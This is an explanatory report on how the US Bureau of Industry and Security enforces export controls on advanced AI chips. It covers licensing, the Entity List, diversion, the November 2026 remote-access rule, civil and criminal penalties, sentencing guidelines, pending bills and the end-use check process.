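# How the US Bureau of Industry and Security enforces chip export controls: end-use checks, investigations and penalties

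## Chip export controls and the agency that enforces them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. These include advanced computer chips, because the processors that train a commercial chatbot can also run weapons simulations or support a cyberattack. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips, the servers that contain them and the machines that make them, mainly to keep them from China. BIS writes these restrictions, decides on export license applications, and investigates people who ship without a required license.

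The agency's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). One section of the act, which BIS cites in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), authorizes it to regulate exports and the later movement of the same goods abroad. Another lets it keep lists of foreign parties that threaten US security or foreign policy, and restrict what anyone may send them. BIS implements the act through detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Lawyers call an item covered by these rules "subject to the EAR". Such an item does not necessarily need a license, and most exports leave the country without one.

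### Export licenses and the items that need them

An export license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The applicant names the item, the buyer, any companies that will handle the goods on the way, the final user and the intended use. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, then approves the application, approves it with conditions or refuses it. In calendar year 2025 it processed about 30,500 applications, taking 62 days on average, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The regulations also specify whether an application faces a "presumption of denial," meaning officials will usually refuse it, or "case-by-case review," meaning they start with no set answer.

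Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and what the recipient will do with it. For AI chips, the item test depends mostly on total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The main threshold that BIS adopted in October 2023 was 4,800, with lower limits for chips that have high performance relative to their area. Ordinary laptop processors score far below 4,800. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covers equipment for making advanced chips, such as certain lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon) and certain tools that deposit or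 etch thin layers of material.

China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. Advanced chips need a license to go there. They also need one to go to a Chinese company elsewhere, as BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The requirement applies wherever the buyer operates if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. For example, chips sent to a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary have needed a license since November 17, 2023, when BIS introduced this test.

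### The Entity List

Some license requirements apply to specific buyers. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign companies, institutes and individuals that nobody may send controlled items to without a license. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes a typical round of additions, in which BIS listed firms in Türkiye, Russia, China, India, Malaysia and Singapore. BIS required a license for every item subject to the EAR, including items that anyone else could buy freely, and set a presumption of denial with narrow exceptions. Its reasons for listing the firms included that some had sent US goods on to Russia, supplied Chinese companies already on the list, or been evasive during an end-use check. An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer to confirm that it is genuine and that the goods are where they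 should be.

BIS adds to the list in bursts. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 143 additions between March and October 2025, one removal that November, and no changes in the first half of 2026.

BIS has traditionally applied the list only to the names and addresses on it, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign firm that listed parties own by half or more. BIS suspended the rule about six weeks later, during trade negotiations with China, and has since extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. For advanced chips, the headquarters test fills part of the gap because a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a license whether or not it is on any list. Neither measure does much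 about a firm that conceals who owns it.

### Reexports, in-country transfers and diversion

US export controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and passing it to a new user within the same foreign country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require a license, even when everyone involved is foreign.

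The rules also reach goods that have never been in the United States. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, an item made abroad can be subject to the EAR if its production depended on certain American technology, software or equipment. The rule for advanced computing items applies to shipments to any country. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

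"Diversion" means the delivery of a controlled item to a user, use or country other than the one declared or permitted. Suppose a manufacturer in California sells a server with eight advanced chips to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, and the order names a Malaysian university as the final user. The reseller takes delivery, labels the server "office equipment" and ships it to a company in Shenzhen. That second shipment is an unlicensed reexport, and the server has been diverted even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong. If the reseller had instead driven the server across town to the Malaysian branch of a Chinese company, the diversion would have been an in-country transfer, and customs officers would have had no chance to notice it because the server would not have crossed a border.

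Diversion differs from transshipment, which means shipping goods to one country through another. Much ordinary trade passes through Singapore or Hong Kong this way. Transshipment is lawful in itself, but smugglers can use it to hide where goods are going.

### Who does the enforcing

BIS has a licensing side and an enforcement side. Within the enforcement side, Export Enforcement, two offices matter for chips. The Office of Export Enforcement employs special agents, who are criminal investigators with the power to make arrests, carry out search warrants and carry firearms. The Office of Enforcement Analysis employs analysts, who study license applications, shipping records and intelligence. They select the foreign buyers that officials should visit for end-use checks, and they pass leads to the agents. Most of the visits fall to export control officers, BIS officials at US embassies and consulates,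 who conducted about 88% of the checks in fiscal year 2025 according to BIS. (A third office enforces rules against joining foreign boycotts and has little to do with chips.)

BIS can impose civil penalties on its own authority and bar a company from taking part in US exports, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. BIS and the Justice Department can reach different conclusions about the same conduct. Miller & Chevalier describe one case in which both took action and one in which only BIS did. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, settled with BIS and pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over unlicensed exports to China. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch paid BIS a civil penalty over items for the Chinese company Huawei, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing Bosch's cooperation and its own report of the violations.

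Other agencies investigate too. The FBI tends to join cases that involve espionage or a foreign government's procurement. Homeland Security Investigations, the main investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, pursues smuggling and has its own authority over export crimes. Customs and Border Protection officers at the ports can open outbound cargo and hold or seize it. These roles overlap, and large cases are usually joint. For example, BIS lists its Office of Export Enforcement as "co-lead" investigator in the prosecution that began in March 2026 over servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro.

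### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The current controls began on October 7, 2022, when BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. It also restricted the supply of goods for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. The first chip controls depended on both a chip's processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia responded with models for China that kept most of the performance but had slower links. A year later, BIS revised the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and the companion rule on equipment, dropping the test of link speed and extending the license requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China.

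In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on further chipmaking equipment. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the next month, BIS presumed that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips unless the factory making or packaging them for another company could show otherwise. This made it harder for a front company to order controlled chips under a false description. That month's most ambitious measure, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. The new Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It remained in the regulations, unenforced,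 for the next eighteen months, and exporters had to work out from guidance which of the older requirements still applied.

In April 2025, BIS restricted direct sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the 2023 limits, but it began to license the H20 again that summer. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some more powerful chips, allowing approved Chinese buyers to obtain Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions.

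### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS tightened the rules for third countries even as direct sales to China became easier. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which binds exporters immediately while the agency collects public comments. The rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Before the rule, a sale to an independent local company in any of the five normally needed no license unless the seller knew of a prohibited user or use. The rule excludes companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, so an American cloud company can still equip its data center in Malaysia without applying for a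 license. The supplier must report these sales.

A second requirement concerns computing power that customers rent remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, recounts that BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on restricted chips in a Malaysian data center without anyone diverting the chips. Suppliers now need a license if they have "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a data center, in any country, that will give significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a fact is true as well as actual awareness of it, so a seller who ignores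 warning signs can still have knowledge.

Morrison Foerster puts the cutoff for "significant" at a combined total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Chips in separate data centers count together if the operator has networked the sites to work as a unit. An operator that bought its chips for local customers also needs a license before it rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. Operators that already do so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of online shops and social media. It will judge license applications case by case.

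BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual origin. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), linked its timing to pressure on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after press reports that his department had overlooked smuggling. In early December 2026, the rule was barely two weeks old, too new to have an enforcement record.

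### How a license requirement helps enforcement

Before November 19, the manufacturer could ship the server to Kuala Lumpur without a license, and it alone judged whether the reseller looked honest. Officials might first learn of the sale from the electronic filing that exporters make shortly before a shipment departs, which left them only hours or days to react. If the server later turned up in Shenzhen, a case against the manufacturer would depend largely on what the company had known about the reseller's plans.

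Now the manufacturer has to apply for a license before shipping, and officials can examine the buyer while the server is still in California. They can look up who owns the reseller, whether its address is a real office and whether the university knows about the order. They can also ask an export control officer to visit, which is called a pre-license check. If they approve the sale, they can attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. For the chips it made eligible for sale to China in January 2026, BIS (2026) required the recipient to demonstrate adequate security procedures and the chips to pass independent testing in the United States. Later inspectors can compare what they find with what the application said. If a seller ships without applying, the violation is also much easier to establish, because BIS does not have to show that the seller foresaw the onward shipment.

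How much the new rule helps depends on how closely officials check license applications. Of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal year 2025, only 54 took place before shipment. One reason may be that so many sales to the riskier transit countries needed no license then. If so, the number should rise under the new rule. But officials will still review most applications only on paper, and a reseller that has deceived the manufacturer with a forged university order can submit the same forgery to a licensing officer.

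## What the law prohibits and the penalties it allows

The penalty for violating the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) depends largely on what the violator knew. BIS can fine a company for an honest mistake, but a court can imprison someone only if prosecutors prove that the person knew the conduct was unlawful.

### Prohibited acts

Section 4819 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, titled *Penalties*, lists the offenses, and part 764 of the EAR largely repeats the list. The broadest offense is any conduct contrary to the act, the EAR, or a license or order issued under them. A reseller that ships the server to Shenzhen without a license commits this offense, as does a manufacturer that ignores a condition of its license.

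Other offenses apply to people who never ship anything. It is unlawful to cause, assist, solicit or attempt a violation, or to conspire to commit one. It is also unlawful to buy, store, transport, finance or service an item knowing that someone has violated the rules in connection with it or is about to. A warehouse in Singapore or a bank in Hong Kong can commit this offense. The prohibition still applies after the violation, so a manufacturer that learns its server was diverted to Shenzhen may not repair it or supply parts for it without BIS's permission.

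Making a false statement to a US agency is a separate offense, whether the statement is made directly or through another person. If the reseller gives the manufacturer a forged university order and the manufacturer copies the university's name into its export filing, the reseller has broken the law even if customs officers stop the server at the port. The statute also treats statements to the Commerce Department as continuing, so anyone who made one to obtain a license must notify the department in writing if a material fact or intention changes. This duty has mattered more since November 19, 2026, because many more sellers must now apply for licenses.

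The remaining offenses are evasion, failing to keep or file required records, altering a license, and violating a denial order, which bars a party from taking part in exports subject to the EAR.

### Liability without fault, knowledge and willfulness

In civil cases, BIS does not have to prove knowledge or intent to establish the broadest offense. If an engineer misclassifies a chip in good faith and the company ships it without a required license, BIS can fine the company. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted liability without fault under the statute that preceded ECRA. The exporter is usually best placed to check its own goods and customers, and officials would often struggle to prove what its employees were thinking.

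Some offenses, including the one that covers storing, financing or servicing diverted goods, require knowledge, and several license requirements also depend on it. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning more. Suppose the manufacturer's sales manager sees that the reseller's delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder and that the payment came from Shenzhen, and decides not to ask why. BIS could argue that the manager knew the server was probably going to China. Before November 19, that knowledge could make an otherwise lawful sale to Malaysia a violation.

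The EAR also treats "reason to know" as a form of knowledge, and BIS has used both expressions in recent cases. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS accused Cadence of having "reason to know" that its customer was an alias for a Chinese military university on the Entity List. In the Bosch case, BIS alleged "knowledge" that Huawei or its affiliates would be the final users. Both companies settled with BIS, so there was no hearing in either case to test how much a company must have noticed.

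Criminal punishment requires willfulness, which usually means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not necessarily which law prohibited it. The Supreme Court explained this meaning in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, and courts have applied it to export crimes. Prosecutors must prove willfulness beyond a reasonable doubt, and they often do so with evidence of concealment, such as false labels, invented customers or messages about avoiding customs.

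The sales manager who decided not to ask questions knew that the server was probably going to China, but may have believed that selling to a Malaysian company was legal anyway. BIS could fine the manufacturer on those facts, but a criminal case against the manager would require evidence that the manager knew the sale was illegal.

### Red flags and the May 2025 guidance

A red flag is a fact about a transaction that should make an exporter suspect an illegal user, use or destination. General guidance in the EAR allows an exporter to rely on a customer's statements if there are no red flags and no specific rule requires a check. If there is a red flag, the exporter has to inquire and resolve the doubt before shipping. An exporter that ships without resolving it gives BIS evidence that it acted with knowledge.

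In May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also published guidance on how buyers divert AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes the guidance as a list of common diversion tactics and warning signs, some specific to data centers. One sign is a data center without enough power, cooling or floor space for the chips it has ordered. This test is useful because a reseller who can forge a purchase order may still be unable to show a building with enough electricity. Ninety-five eight-chip H100 servers, for example, can draw roughly a megawatt.

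BIS issued two related documents at the same time. In one, it presumed that dealings in certain Chinese AI chips would violate US controls, which makes it hard for a buyer to claim ignorance about them. In the other, it explained when controls might apply to training AI models for parties in certain countries.

An August 2025 criminal complaint shows how investigators use such signs. It charged two Chinese nationals with exporting advanced chips through ALX Solutions, a California company founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips in the case. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the complaint, the company allegedly described controlled chips as low-technology goods, named freight forwarders as the final recipients, and sold to businesses with no apparent history of using such items or equipment to run them. The money came from parties not named on the shipping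 documents. ALX had also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. Investigators present these facts together because a freight forwarder's address or a third-party payment can have an innocent explanation, but it is harder to find one that covers all the facts.

The May 2025 guidance makes it easier to prove what a seller knew, but it did not create a new offense, and missing a red flag does not by itself violate the EAR. A chip distributor can no longer easily claim that it saw no significance in a data center without enough electricity, because BIS had publicly identified the problem. Smugglers can also use the guidance to learn which details to fake, so a buyer without obvious red flags may simply have prepared well. Red flags prove less in a criminal case, where prosecutors need evidence that the defendant recognized the conduct as illegal.

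### The maximum penalties

A person who willfully violates ECRA faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A convicted person also forfeits property used in the crime, the gross proceeds and the goods themselves. A separate federal sentencing law allows a fine of twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more than $1 million.

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and agencies normally raise such amounts every January for inflation. It has been $374,474 since January 2025, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts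 because the government shutdown had prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data that the law requires for the calculation.

For a small shipment, the fixed sum determines the maximum. If a company sends two chips worth $60,000 to China without a license, twice the value is only $120,000, so BIS can fine it up to $374,474. For a $3 million sale of servers, twice the value is $6 million, and that is the maximum. The two limits meet where

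2 × value = $374,474, so value = $187,237.

An eight-chip H100 server has usually sold for more than $187,237, so the doubling rule applies to most cases involving even one complete server.

The maximum applies to each violation, so a smuggler who splits a large order can face a higher total penalty. Suppose a seller divides the $3 million order into 30 shipments of $100,000 to attract less attention. Each shipment is small enough for the fixed sum of $374,474 to apply, so the maximum for all 30 violations is about $11.2 million.

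BIS sometimes collects the maximum penalty. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony by the head of BIS enforcement, describes the $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay in February 2026 as a statutory maximum.

### How BIS calculates a civil fine

Many civil cases end in settlement, and BIS's guidelines for settling them are in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*. According to the guidelines, an investigation can lead to no action, a warning letter, a civil case or a referral to the Justice Department. BIS often takes no action or sends a warning letter for isolated mistakes and simple carelessness. If a violation deserves more than a warning but is not egregious and did no serious harm to national security, BIS may settle without a fine and require measures such as staff training.

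If BIS seeks a fine, it starts with a base penalty that depends on whether the case is egregious and whether the company itself reported the violation. The table shows the base penalty for the two examples under the current formulas.

| Type of case | Base penalty | $60,000 shipment | $3 million sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the transaction value | $30,000 | $1.5 million |
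| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the transaction value | $60,000 | $3 million |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the statutory maximum | $187,237 | $3 million |
| Egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the statutory maximum | $374,474 | $6 million |

Calling a case egregious raises the base penalty proportionally more for small shipments. The base penalty rises more than sixfold for the $60,000 shipment but only doubles for the $3 million sale.

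BIS then raises or lowers the figure. The aggravating factors are willful or reckless conduct, awareness of the conduct, harm to the purposes of the controls, and a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation. To assess willfulness and recklessness, BIS considers whether the company hid its conduct, whether it was part of a pattern, and how senior the people involved were. The mitigating factors are prompt corrective action, exceptional cooperation, and the likelihood that BIS would have granted a license for the export. A company's size, experience, record, and the quality of its compliance program can count for or against it.

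The harm factor is likely to weigh heavily in AI chip cases. Officials consider how sensitive the item is and whether a license application would have faced a presumption of denial. A company that shipped H200s to China in 2025 is worse off on the second point than one that shipped them after January 2026, when BIS moved such chips to case-by-case review.

The guidelines apply only to settlements. If a company refuses to settle, BIS can take the case to an administrative law judge, who hears evidence in the agency's own proceedings. BIS usually charges only the most serious violation per transaction in cases that settle early, but if a case goes to a hearing, it reserves the right to bring every available charge and seek more than the guideline amount. Companies therefore have a strong reason to settle even when they doubt BIS's interpretation of the rules.

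The current penalty formulas date from September 2024. Before then, according to BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), the base penalty for a self-disclosed, non-egregious violation was capped at $125,000, even on a $100 million transaction. BIS concluded that this gave companies little reason to invest in compliance. Without the cap, the base penalty on a $100 million transaction can reach $50 million.

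BIS also deleted its published percentage discounts, such as a reduction of up to 25% for a first violation. It argued that companies had treated the discounts as entitlements even when the rest of the case was serious. The change gives officials more freedom to fit the fine to the facts. But it also makes fines harder to predict, although BIS's *Penalties* page lists predictability among the aims of the 2024 revision. A company can now compare its fine only with earlier settlements, whose facts are never quite the same.

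### Voluntary self-disclosure

A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's own report of a possible violation to BIS. It generally earns credit only if it arrives before BIS or another US agency learns of the same conduct from someone else. A disclosure that earns credit halves the maximum base penalty in both egregious and non-egregious cases.

Since 2024, BIS has had two procedures for companies that disclose their own violations. A company can report minor or technical violations in a short account and combine those from a single quarter in one submission. BIS aims to close these cases within 60 days, with no action or a warning letter. A violation with any aggravating factor requires a full account with supporting documents, and BIS investigates it. BIS can still refer a disclosed violation to the Justice Department.

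A company's incentive to disclose a violation depends on how often BIS finds violations by other means. Suppose the $3 million sale was not egregious and BIS would impose the full base penalty. The fine would be $1.5 million if the company disclosed the violation. If it stayed silent, the fine would be $3 million if BIS found out and nothing otherwise, so silence has the lower expected fine whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. In 2024, BIS tried to change this calculation by making deliberate silence about a significant violation an aggravating factor. If that led BIS to treat the case as egregious, the fine for silence could reach $6 million, which would lower the threshold to 25%. Real decisions also depend on legal costs, reputation and the risk of prosecution.

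Self-disclosure is better at revealing mistakes by established companies than at exposing smugglers, because a front company set up to divert chips has nothing to gain from reporting itself. A chipmaker's disclosure may also be how BIS first learns of a suspicious distributor.

Dealing in an illegally exported item can itself be an offense, so a company used to need BIS's permission to retrieve a diverted server. Since the 2024 revision, it can bring the server back to the United States after notifying BIS. Any other dealing with the server, such as servicing it abroad, still needs permission. The revision also lets anyone involved request that permission, even if another party made the disclosure.

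### Denial orders

Besides imposing fines, BIS can issue a denial order, which prohibits a party from taking part in any way in transactions subject to the EAR and prohibits everyone else from taking part in such transactions with it. For a company that relies on American chips, software or factory equipment, this can be far more damaging than a fine. In April 2018, BIS activated a suspended denial order against the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE after finding that the company had made false statements. Within weeks, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow.

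The order against ZTE had been part of a settlement, and BIS had suspended it on condition that the company kept to the terms. BIS often uses suspended orders to put pressure on a company without immediately cutting off its suppliers, many of which may be American. ECRA sets no maximum length for a denial order that BIS imposes as a civil penalty, and BIS can limit an order to particular goods, destinations or customers.

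The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement can issue a temporary denial order to stop a violation that is under way or about to happen, without first hearing from the target. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can generally renew it for another 180, or for up to a year if there is a pattern of repeated violations. This lets BIS act against a suspected smuggler while agents are still collecting evidence for a full case.

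BIS can also deny export privileges for up to ten years after certain criminal convictions, including for smuggling, conspiracy or lying to officials. It can extend the denial to people and companies with ties to the convicted person, for example through ownership or a senior position. This helps stop a smuggler from evading the denial through a new company, which can be registered in a few days. But BIS has to discover the connection first, and it may miss a new firm registered in the name of a friend or relative.

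### Time limits

BIS generally has five years from a violation to begin a civil penalty case. Prosecutors have the same time to bring most export charges, although for a continuing conspiracy they can count from its last act. For a single shipment of chips to China in October 2022, just after the first controls took effect, the period expires in October 2027. Companies negotiating with BIS often sign agreements to pause the five-year period.

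The five-year limitations period can be short in a diversion case. Investigators may first hear about a server long after it left the United States, and they then have to obtain bank and company records from other countries. In 2024 Congress extended the period to ten years for violations of US sanctions law but left it at five for ECRA violations.

### Related criminal charges

Prosecutors rarely charge defendants under ECRA alone. They add charges of money laundering, falsifying export documents and conspiracy, each with its own maximum prison term.

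| Charge | Typical conduct in a chip case | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willful violation of ECRA, including conspiracy | Shipping controlled chips to China without a license | 20 years |
| Money laundering | Sending money into the United States to pay for smuggling | 20 years |
| Smuggling goods from the United States | Exporting chips unlawfully, or buying or hiding them for unlawful export | 10 years |
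| General conspiracy | Agreeing to commit a federal crime and taking a step toward it | 5 years |
| False export filing | Naming a false buyer or destination in the electronic filing | 5 years |
| False statement to federal officials | Lying to an agent about where the chips went | 5 years |

The additional charges let prosecutors use whatever evidence is strongest. The smuggling law applies to a warehouse owner who knowingly hides chips for illegal export, even if they never leave the country. A false filing leaves a written record, so it may be easier to prove than the route the goods took. It also carries a civil fine of up to $17,412, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. A money laundering charge can apply to someone who only handled payments from China.

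These charges also make plea agreements easier. Prosecutors can drop the ECRA count and let a defendant plead guilty to general conspiracy, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. When a defendant is convicted on several counts, judges usually let the sentences run at the same time, so the maximum terms in the table are rarely added together.

### Why sentences fall well below 20 years

When sentencing a defendant, federal judges begin with the US Sentencing Commission's guidelines. The guidelines assign an offense level to each type of crime, adjust it for the circumstances, and combine it with the defendant's criminal record to give a range of months in prison. Judges must consider the range but do not have to follow it.

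Export violations fall under guideline 2M5.1. In the 2025 edition, the offense level is 26 if the defendant evaded "national security controls" and 14 in most other cases. Suppose a jury convicts an employee who helped ship the servers to Shenzhen. If the employee has no criminal record and did not direct anyone else, the offense level drops from 26 to 24, which has a range of 51 to 63 months. If the employee instead pleads guilty early and accepts responsibility, it drops another three levels to 21, which has a range of 37 to 46 months.

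The organizer of a large smuggling ring would face a longer sentence, because the guidelines add four levels for leading a scheme with at least five participants and an organizer does not receive the first-offender reduction. The result is level 30, with a range of 97 to 121 months, after a trial, or level 27, with a range of 70 to 87 months, after an early guilty plea. For someone without a criminal record, the lowest level with a range that includes 20 years is 37.

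The gap exists partly because the offense level in guideline 2M5.1 does not rise with the value of the goods. Larger losses add levels in a fraud case, but someone who smuggles ten advanced chips starts at the same level as someone who smuggles ten thousand. A judge can consider the quantity when choosing a sentence within the guideline range, or can sentence above the range, but the calculation does not require either.

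A defendant could also dispute the starting level. BIS formally controls advanced AI chips for "regional stability", a separate category from "national security" in the EAR, so a defendant could argue for level 14, which has a range of 15 to 21 months before any reductions. Prosecutors can respond that the chip rules exist to protect national security, whatever category BIS put them in. Whichever starting level applies, a defendant who helps investigators pursue others can receive a sentence below the range.

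### Bills to raise the penalties

Peters told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that ECRA's financial penalties were too low to deter violators, comparing the fixed sum with the roughly $1.2 million maximum for each violation of the arms export law. The comparison matters mainly for small shipments, since ECRA already allows a $6 million fine on a $3 million sale.

The ECRA Penalty Increase Act, H.R. 5853, would raise the fixed amount in the statute from $300,000 to $1.2 million, and the alternative from twice to four times the value of the transaction, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). The maximum civil penalty for the $60,000 shipment would rise from $374,474 to $1.2 million, and the maximum for the $3 million sale from $6 million to $12 million. The two limits would be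 equal for a transaction worth $300,000.

How much this would deter violations depends on the seller. A manufacturer with a 10% profit margin earns $300,000 on the $3 million sale. If it expects a $6 million fine when BIS catches it, the sale stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 5%. With a $12 million fine, that threshold falls to 2.5%. Large companies have assets to lose and may well respond to the higher fine. A shell company with an empty bank account would not, because BIS could not collect either amount. Prison and forfeiture are more serious threats to the people behind it, and the bill would not change those penalties.

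Two other bills aim to make violations easier to find and to prove in time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *119 HR 8202 IH* (2026) would introduce a ten-year limitation period for export control violations. H.R. 6322 would reward and protect whistleblowers, which could help BIS learn about sales that a company chose not to disclose.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three bills on April 22, voting 44 to 0 for the higher fines, 44 to 0 for the longer limitation period and 43 to 1 for the whistleblower program, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). After committee approval, a bill must still pass both chambers and go to the president. In September, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, still described legislation to raise the fines as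 pending.

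## How an end-use check is carried out

An end-use check is BIS's most direct way to learn what happened to a shipment after it left the United States. Officials make most of these visits after delivery, as post-shipment verifications, and a few before shipment, as pre-license checks.

An end-use check has five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, describes them in detail. The audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but chip buyers go through the same process.

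### Targeting and scheduling

Analysts called export compliance specialists choose which buyers to visit by searching millions of shipping records a year for transactions that look risky. BIS's annual targeting strategy gives priority to sensitive goods, emerging technologies and regions of strategic concern. The specialists can also pick sales that needed no license. Until November 19, 2026, the server sent to the reseller in Kuala Lumpur would usually have been such a sale.

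A supervisor has to approve each check. The specialist then asks the exporter for papers that the officer can use on site:

- the face of the export license, if there is one, with all its conditions
- the electronic export filing
- shipping documents, such as an air waybill, purchase order or invoice
- a description, specifications or photographs of the product

With these documents, the officer knows how many units to look for, where they should be and what the buyer may do with them. BIS does not require specialists to obtain every document, so some officers do the check without all of them.

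The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer who will make the visit arranges it with the US embassy and the host government. The notice gives the buyer time to find its records, but a dishonest buyer can also use that time to prepare a deception. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers fooled an inspector with replica servers.

### What the officer looks for

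In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations around the world. For countries outside the officers' territories, BIS uses "Sentinel" teams of special agents who travel from the United States.

In a pre-license check there are no goods to inspect, so the officer checks whether the buyer occupies its stated address, what business it does, and whether it could plausibly use what it has ordered. In a post-shipment verification, the officer accounts for the goods and confirms that the buyer is using them as declared and within the terms of any license. At the Malaysian university, this could mean asking to see the server, comparing its model and serial number with the exporter's papers, and finding out who uses it. If the university had never heard of the order, the officer would have good reason to suspect the reseller. Officers also collect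 evidence such as photographs, emails and shipping documents.

An officer has no power to search a foreign building and sees only what the buyer agrees to show. A post-shipment verification confirms only where the goods are on the day of the visit, and a reseller that passes can ship a server to Shenzhen the following week. Remote use is even harder to detect, because a Chinese company can rent a server over the internet while the server stays where it is supposed to be. An officer checking compliance with the November 2026 rule on remote access would therefore need to see customer contracts and usage records as well as the hardware.

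### Ratings and follow-up

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist has five days from the check to enter the results in BIS's case management system, and a supervisor decides the final rating. In the last step, reporting, the specialist takes any follow-up action the rating requires.

| Rating | Meaning | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
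| Favorable | The buyer is using the item in line with the license and the EAR | None |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorized use | Entry on the Watch List and an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check or find out what happened to the item | Entry on the Watch List and, where the circumstances warrant it, nomination to the Unverified List |

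The Watch List is BIS's internal list of parties whose license applications need closer screening. An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry into whether BIS should open a criminal or administrative case. The audit found that specialists did not always take these steps.

An unverified rating does not show whether anyone broke the law. BIS may give one because the buyer refused to cooperate or does not exist, but also because the buyer moved or its government blocked the visit. Unverified ratings are common. Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

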